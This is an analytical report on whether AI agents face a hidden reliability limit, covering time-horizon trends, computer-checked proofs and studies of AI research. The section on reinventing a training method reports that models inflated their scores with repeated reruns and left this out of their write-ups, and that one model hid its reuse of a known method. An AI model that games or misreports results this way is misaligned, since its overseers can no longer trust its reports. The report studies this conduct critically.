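At success rates of 50% and 80%, both agents show the same exponential growth, and the small differences between them are well within METR's margins of error. But the second agent can never reach 99%, however short the task. A test for such an error floor should therefore repeat short, carefully checked tasks thousands of times with each new generation of models. METR's 2025 finding that models succeeded almost 100% of the time on the shortest tasks isn't precise enough, because "almost 100%" could mean 97% or 99.9%.

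The horizons give somewhat better evidence about the cost reading. If the hazard rate is constant, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon takes about a year to recover, half of Ord's earlier estimate. If k is 0.6, it takes about 20 months. In both cases, each additional nine takes as long as the one before, provided the trend continues.

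METR plots horizons against release dates, however, and developers' spending has been rising too, so the trend doesn't show how much longer horizons cost to achieve. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget and can no longer expand so quickly. Using the agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers have run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Testing the cost reading would require plotting the cost of reaching a fixed success rate on tasks of a fixed length, including the cost of failed attempts and human checking.

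The curves are least useful for testing the impossibility reading, because that reading allows larger models to solve larger problems before they collapse. The curves do show how far any such barrier has moved. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and three years later Opus 4.6 had one about 180 times as long.

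## Case reports of mathematical discoveries checked by computer

Discoveries test the impossibility reading more directly than time horizons do, because an AI system that proves a previously unproved theorem can do at least that much of the reasoning that research needs. In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The cases differ in how much people guided the work and in when a computer checked it, which affects what they imply about reliability.

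### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force.

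OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents running at once, reading a stored copy of the internet, running code and sending each other messages. They found the proof after 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. The developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes proof cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the proof's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

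Even at one error per million tokens, the agents would have made 130,000 errors in this much text. If every error were permanent and fatal, as in LeCun's formula, the search would have had no chance. But most of the text was never part of the final argument, and the agents could abandon a bad idea without spoiling the rest.

In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that the breakdown can happen without any outside force. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they relied heavily on AI and followed one of the routes experts had expected to work. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. This proof also has a Lean version.

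### Two results on the difficulty of computation

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest case of work without human guidance. It also removed the support for two theorems about the speed of attention. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. A 2^o(n) running time means that, for a problem with n variables, the time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive number c, however small. OpenAI released its own AI-made refutation with a Lean proof, and Lance Fortnow noted that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

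In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote at the time that both proofs have Lean versions. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Each combines products formed by multiplying one number from every row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts some of them and can be computed quickly. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

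A wide search might find an algorithm by chance. The VP ≠ VNP proofs had to rule out every possible method of a certain kind, so they are evidence that the systems can also produce general arguments.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the conjecture implies the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below x can stray from its expected value.

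In August 2026, an unreleased Claude model raised a lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2% in a question about the zeros of the zeta function that is related to the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. In October, an OpenAI model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer explain in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that this limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that is about 10^21, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit the error to about 10^12.

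Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding the work to a real setting that resembled it. From there, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One step of the argument applies an operation called a theta lift many times in a row. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for a sum of length one million. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians.

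The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, confirmed within a day that the proof is correct.

### How a checker turns unreliable attempts into a reliable result

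With a proof checker such as Lean, an unreliable model can still produce reliable results if it makes enough attempts. Suppose a model finds a correct formal proof in one attempt out of a thousand. It then needs 1,000 attempts on average, and about 2,300 for a 90% chance of at least one success. Lean rejects all the failures, so every proof the system releases is correct, although the model is wrong 99.9% of the time. A neural network in Lean's place would accept some of the incorrect proofs.

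Lean can also check a proof in parts, so the model has to redo only the parts that fail. For example, Anthropic's agents worked from a plan of smaller theorems when they translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. They finished in a little under two weeks and used about six billion tokens.

A model with no chance of finding a proof would fail however many times it tried, so these successes are evidence against the impossibility reading. They are weaker evidence against the error-floor reading, because a model that was nearly always wrong could have made the same discoveries if a perfect checker rejected its errors.

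But two OpenAI projects from 2026 give some evidence about how reliable the models were before any formal check. OpenAI's agents had already found their Navier–Stokes proof when GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean. OpenAI doesn't mention a proof checker in the search itself, where the agents had to catch enough of their own errors to reach a true theorem. In OpenAI's October release, more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

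### The yield of OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The table combines these totals with the shares that Leech and colleagues give for full solutions and special cases.

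| Outcome | Problems | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 38 | 0.9% |
| No published result | about 3,628 | 90.7% |

One system got a publishable result on 9.3% of problems that people had failed to solve, or 5.9% if only full solutions count. This rate depends on the choice of problems, and Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so few were lucky finds of a single exception.

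The 9.3% yield doesn't measure reliability, because it doesn't show how the model failed on the other 3,628 problems. If the model returned no proof for them, it made no errors there. If it wrote a confident false proof for each, which OpenAI then discarded, it was wrong about nine times out of ten. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

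The published papers give a better idea of the error rate. OpenAI withdrew three within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. After four days, 17 of the 722 papers (2.4%) had known faults. The true share is probably higher, because experts had not had time to read most of the papers.

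An error rate of 2% would be respectable for new mathematics, but errors matter more when results build on one another. If each paper independently had a 98% chance of being right, a result that relied on a chain of 30 papers would hold only 55% of the time. The October release already had short chains. Its proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new papers. A Lean proof for every paper in a chain would stop errors from accumulating, but none of the three withdrawn papers had one.

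According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, each problem with a result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, not counting the cost of checking. That is cheap compared with months of a mathematician's salary. The estimate excludes the proof about zeros above 7/8, which OpenAI did not obtain by its standard procedure.

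### What a Lean proof leaves open

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the claim false. Lean would still accept it as a statement, but no proof of it would pass. The opposite mistake, a definition that accidentally makes a hard theorem easy, is more dangerous.

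Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean. The formal statement sometimes doesn't match the theorem. Of 290 theorems in the October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers covered Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code proved only a corollary.

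Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom's system proved a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. That statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warn that a rushed effort to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

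The Riemann proof passes all four tests. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis, so the statement did not come from the system that proved it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two separate tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

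Even a valid Lean proof of the right statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a short proof about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 into Lean. The original proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a correct Lean proof, which hid the error in the original.

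Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper controls a function up to m derivatives by requiring control of m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result requires m + 5. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the paper can't rely on the Lean check for it.

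### How much people guided the work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, raised the issue of human guidance on 22 November, two days after Alpöge released the Riemann proof. If an expert had to guide the system at every step, its success would be little evidence of what AI could discover alone.

People helped with Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's staff started the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which suggested such problems were within reach. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.

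The rumour turned out to be about work by Alpöge and Buckmaster on a related problem. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. That affects who deserves credit, and possibly how original the agents' ideas were, but not whether the proof is correct.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took more expert guidance. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which reported that Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude over months, while most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose which ideas to combine and in what setting. Nobody has shown that Claude would have found the proof without this guidance, so the case is weak evidence that AI can do such research alone.

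The objection doesn't establish a general limit, however, because it doesn't hold for the other cases. A Claude model found the core of the fast 3-SAT algorithm without human input, and most of the October results needed one prompt each. People still chose the problems, which is an important part of research, but they didn't supply the steps.

By Alpöge's account, people mainly provided direction, whereas a limit on reliability would require them to find and fix the system's errors. Lean did the final checking. Good direction can make up for some unreliability by reducing the number of dead ends, so measuring its effect would require running the same model with and without an expert.

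People also find long arguments hard to get right. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

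### Proofs that nobody understands

Soon after the Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede asked in *After Math* (2026) what AI would mean for the aims of mathematics. In the later *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something people can grasp and share, because it then gives each reader a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone else. Seventeen million lines of code don't give a human reader that reason.

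This objection is mostly about the purpose of mathematics. It would support a limit on reliability if proofs that nobody understands were more likely to be false, but the Riemann proof has passed stricter checks than most published mathematics. Readers have to trust software, though they can run several independent checkers themselves. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares such proofs with chess programs, which undoubtedly beat grandmasters even though nobody can say what chess insight the numbers in their neural networks contain.

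Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but they need to understand the proof to apply its methods to other problems. For example, they have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without understanding the proof of the hypothesis, but they can't yet apply the proof's methods elsewhere. Tao expects the proof to take some time to digest, and it seems at first sight to use the full power of modern work in several fields. If AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, human understanding will become a bottleneck, even if every proof is correct.

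That bottleneck may matter less to AI systems. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release already cite the result about zeros above 7/8. Some AI-made results are also easy for people to follow, such as the simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Which readings the proofs refute

In pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, these cases refute the impossibility reading in any form that matters to current research. A defender could still cite the 3,628 problems on which OpenAI published no result, though people haven't solved those either. A defender could also argue that the models may not be plain transformers, since their designs are unpublished.

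The cases also refute the error-floor reading for systems with a sound proof checker and a correct formal statement. For a model without a checker, the known fault rate of 2.4% in the October papers suggests that any floor in mathematics is fairly low. That rate can't rule out a floor, since OpenAI chose which papers to publish and experts haven't read them all.

This evidence weakens the cost reading but doesn't rule it out. A few thousand dollars for an open problem, or several million for one of the most famous, is affordable. But these are prices for finding a proof once. They don't show how much it would cost to raise the yield from 9% to 90%, or to make an unchecked proof as trustworthy as a checked one.

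## Studies of AI research whose results are slow or hard to check

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. A biologist may wait months to learn whether a hypothesis was right, and a machine-learning paper can rest on a badly chosen data set even if every statement in it is true. Errors in such work end up in the conclusions unless somebody notices them. The checked proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about this kind of research, so a hidden limit remains most plausible here.

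### Slow and noisy feedback

Slow checking also means fewer graded results for reinforcement learning. A developer can generate thousands of formal proofs with a model and grade them all overnight, but a laboratory that runs ten six-week experiments at a time gets about 87 results a year.

Asking experts is faster than running an experiment but less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that the second committee accepted about 50% of the papers the first had accepted and about 17% of those it had rejected. If a model were trained on such verdicts, much of its reward would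 depend on luck, and it could increase that reward by learning what impresses reviewers.

### Reinventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

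On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared equal training times and counted only legitimate improvements. Even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

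If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat their average by about 1.5 points, although nothing has improved. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell this from a small discovery. Errors reached the conclusions even though the task had a numerical score, because each measurement was expensive and noisy and the models chose which ones to report. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

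Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up didn't mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model did not match the published result. The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

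The comparison is partly unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked, and many ideas that people try fail. A fairer test would give human researchers the same starting point and computing budget, without telling them the answer. One invention is also too few to estimate how often models fail at this kind of work.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works on tables have changed in character. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and GPU time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers on the conference's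 scale, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and gave them a 2 and a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistics, such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. Eleven of the researchers' collaborators had answered a survey beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

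The agents' research judgement was much weaker. They began with hypotheses like the original authors', but dropped them after tests on small data sets they had hand-picked or made up. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few warning signals inside the model, found they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

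The agents did correct some of their own mistakes. When a replication seemed to reverse the second paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and in both projects the agents dropped attractive claims that further tests did not support. Epoch AI's experience was different, perhaps because its agents had a score to beat.

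However, the agents rarely corrected a bad plan. AI reviewers criticised their drafts over about fifteen rounds, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It made many of the criticisms the human experts later made, but it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

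Kirgis and colleagues think this may be a case where checking is easier than solving. If so, an AI reviewer could supply the reward that research otherwise lacks, as DeepSeek's trained verifier did for proofs. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the failures weren't specific to one company's model. The sample is still only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers.

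### Tasks that people had to judge

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff graded the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The trend is more encouraging than those results. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". If both this assessment and the staff's verdict are right, the bar must be lower than practical usefulness. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

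An AI's choice of what to study is even harder to score. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picked its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty and generality. Nobody compared these ratings with human ones. During development, the kind of research the agent did depended on the one or two sentences that set its field.

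Long Yue reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that planning made up only a small share of what agents wrote for researchers at OpenAI between January and August 2026. Planning included deciding what to do and whether to continue or stop. The share is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

### Hypotheses that laboratories confirmed

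In experimental sciences, experiments can take the place of a proof checker, so a model may often be wrong and still be useful if testing its ideas is affordable.

In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), Yuan Guan, Gary Peltz and colleagues at Stanford tested suggestions from Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini. The system proposed targeting three regulators of gene activity to treat liver scarring. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. One of these drugs, vorinostat, was already approved in the US to treat a cancer. Peltz had also picked two drugs, and neither worked.

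One of the system's three hypotheses failed, and with only three tested, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The discovery may also be less new than it looks. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs the system had identified were already well known to counter fibrosis. A drug that works in cultured tissue may still fail in patients, and only clinical trials can show whether it does.

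Google and Yale University announced another confirmed prediction in October 2025, made by C2S-Scale, a language model they had trained on data about individual cells. They used it to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and find one that would make tumours more visible to the immune system only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this. In the laboratory, silmitasertib combined with a low dose of the signalling protein interferon increased the display of the relevant molecules on cells by about 50%, while silmitasertib alone had no effect. Google's announcement gave no failure rate for the model's other predictions, so the result is evidence that such a system can make a discovery, but not of how reliably it can do so.

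The missing failure rates matter because experiments are slow. If 99 out of 100 hypotheses were wrong, the laboratory that gets 87 results a year would confirm less than one hypothesis a year. A system with a proof checker could easily work with the same failure rate.

### Faster research at Anthropic

The failures in these tests contrast with evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which METR had access to internal data and staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. It observed no bottleneck that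 would stop the pace from increasing further.

Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether a hidden limit exists. The company said it removed information that could help other developers. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies heavily on a capabilities index, and such indexes draw mainly on benchmarks whose answers developers can check.

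A doubling of the pace would be possible even if AI contributed nothing to research judgement. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding and running experiments take 60% of research time and AI makes them ten times faster, research as a whole becomes about 2.2 times faster. Making them instantaneous would raise that only to 2.5, because people would still need the other 40% of the time. A speedup well beyond 2.5 would be evidence that AI had begun to take over the judgement too.

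Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is too high if those models overrate research as Epoch AI's agents overrated their own results. It also doesn't measure whether the work Claude led was correct.

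An earlier case is a reason for caution about such internal figures. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had used as part of its evidence that AI was not yet automating research. It found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. The August estimate used a different method, but outsiders can't yet repeat it.

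METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, gives firmer evidence for one kind of task. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But a program's running time is quick to measure, so this result doesn't show whether Fable 5 would help as much with choosing a research question.

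### A lasting limit or a lag

The weakness on hard-to-check research could be a lasting limit, or it could disappear as feedback and training improve. Models from two companies failed in the same ways, and neither a known answer nor repeated criticism was enough to produce good research. Both findings are consistent with a lasting limit. But these models were of similar age and trained in similar ways, so later models may not have the same weaknesses.

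Models improved at designing evaluations within a year, which is consistent with a lag. Owen and Bye likewise report that recent models score far better on their test than models would have a year earlier. Developers can also try the obvious remedy of training models on expert judgements of research.

Slow feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because human scientists face it too. A scientist may complete only a few dozen projects in a career, yet many develop good judgement about what to try next. If models need thousands of graded projects to develop the same judgement, the obstacle is how little they learn from each one, which is close to Sutskever's diagnosis. A better learning method might fix this without replacing the transformer.

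Tracking progress on both kinds of task would help show whether agents face a limit on hard-to-check tasks or are only behind on them. Suppose that, at the same success rate, agents can now do checkable tasks that take 16 hours but hard-to-check tasks that take only one hour, and that the length of the checkable tasks they can do doubles every four months. The table shows three possible trends for hard-to-check tasks. In the first, the length also doubles every four months, so it stays 16 months behind. In the second, it doubles once a year. In the third, it levels off at three hours.

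| Time from now | Checkable tasks | Constant lag | Slower growth | Limit of three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 128 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 2 years | 1,024 hours | 64 hours | 4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 3 years | 8,192 hours | 512 hours | 8 hours | 3.0 hours |

One year of data would be enough to recognise a constant lag, but telling slow growth from a limit could take two or three years. The slower growth Naam found in OpenAI's delegated work is consistent with either slow growth or a limit, and it covers only the four months from June to October.

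Such a comparison would need new unpublished questions for each generation of models, with experts grading the resulting work to the same standard each time. The graders would also have to assess human papers without knowing who wrote them, since people's work fails peer review too. They should record both the share of papers they accept and the share of claims that turn out to be false or misleading. If the share of false or misleading claims stopped falling over several generations while scores on checkable tasks kept rising, that would be strong evidence for the error-floor reading in this kind of research. Laboratories could do something similar by listing every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it and publishing the failures.

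Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. That should give a better estimate of how often current agents fail, but the three models are too close in age to reveal a trend.

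## Expert judgement and analogy: why a limit is taken seriously without direct evidence

Many researchers suspected a limit well before anyone tested agents on hard-to-check research. Some of their reasons come from statistics and the history of technology, and others from years of watching how neural networks learn. None of these reasons is direct evidence, but some would justify caution even if no experiment had found a problem.

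### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model completes n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, which is about

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing 99.99% reliability takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and each additional nine takes ten times as many. A computer can run 30,000 software tests overnight, but an expert checking one research result a week would need about 600 years to check 30,000.

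Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have long had this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The observer should put the chance of another t hours without a failure at

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 1,000 more is 50%, and the chance of 10,000 more is only 9%. An observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years, before the chance of a billion more reached 50%.

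An observer with good reasons to trust the program can conclude more from the same record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using such reasons openly, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, after 1,000 tasks without a failure, one standard assumption gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 and another gives about 1 in 2,000. Two experts can therefore reasonably disagree about a hidden limit after seeing the same flawless tests.

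The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of future work, and a few unusual inputs can cause most of the failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school word problems. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the errors by the small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b came in versions where 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. Voting among several answers concentrated the errors further, because it removed only the random ones. By focusing on the inputs most likely to cause errors, the researchers could measure failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs. This helps when a problem has many variants with known answers, but an open research question doesn't have these.

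Faster computers help with only part of the problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The main doubt is then whether the software that grades the tests is correct.

These calculations explain how a limit could escape notice, but they would be just as correct if there were no limit. They also apply to people. No mathematician has written 30,000 papers, let alone done so without an error. Mathematicians still make progress because other people find their mistakes later.

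### Trends without a theory

Researchers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, because its average error follows a power law in its size, training data and computing power. They can't use this law to forecast which abilities the model will have. In the 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel said he knew of no equally clean relationship for the training that comes after text prediction. Sutskever doubted that scaling up a hundredfold would transform everything, and expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

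The growth in METR's time horizons is also an observed trend with no theory behind it, so nothing guarantees the next doubling. But people who predict a stall have no theory either. The trend continued through a major change of method, when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, and then became steeper.

AI has stalled before. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems out of thousands of hand-written rules, but the systems became too expensive to extend and maintain. Earlier, in 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons, the simple neural networks of the time, could not compute parity unless some unit received the whole input. Interest in neural networks fell, then recovered in the 1980s, when researchers found a practical way to train networks with more layers.

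These episodes are good evidence that early success can end in a plateau. They are weaker evidence for a permanent limit, since researchers could identify what had gone wrong and eventually got past it. The perceptron case is also a reason for caution about proofs, because Minsky and Papert's theorem was correct but had little bearing on the networks that came later.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving is the usual example of a technology that looked almost finished for years. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that a Tesla seemed to do everything but still had a long way to go in reliability, and that language models might be in a similar position. Karpathy told Patel that a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014 made him think the technology was very close. During his later five years at Tesla, the company gained only two or three nines of reliability.

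Karpathy believes that each nine takes the same amount of work, but older data suggest that later nines can take more. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which programmers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. If that pattern continued, a tenfold improvement, or one nine, would take about 80 times as much testing. This is because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so those that remain are rarer and harder to find.

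This is some of the better evidence for the cost reading, though it comes from one program whose testers waited for faults to appear. Targeted searches like those of Kim and colleagues can find rare faults sooner. Retraining a model may also remove many kinds of error at once, whereas a programmer usually fixes one fault at a time.

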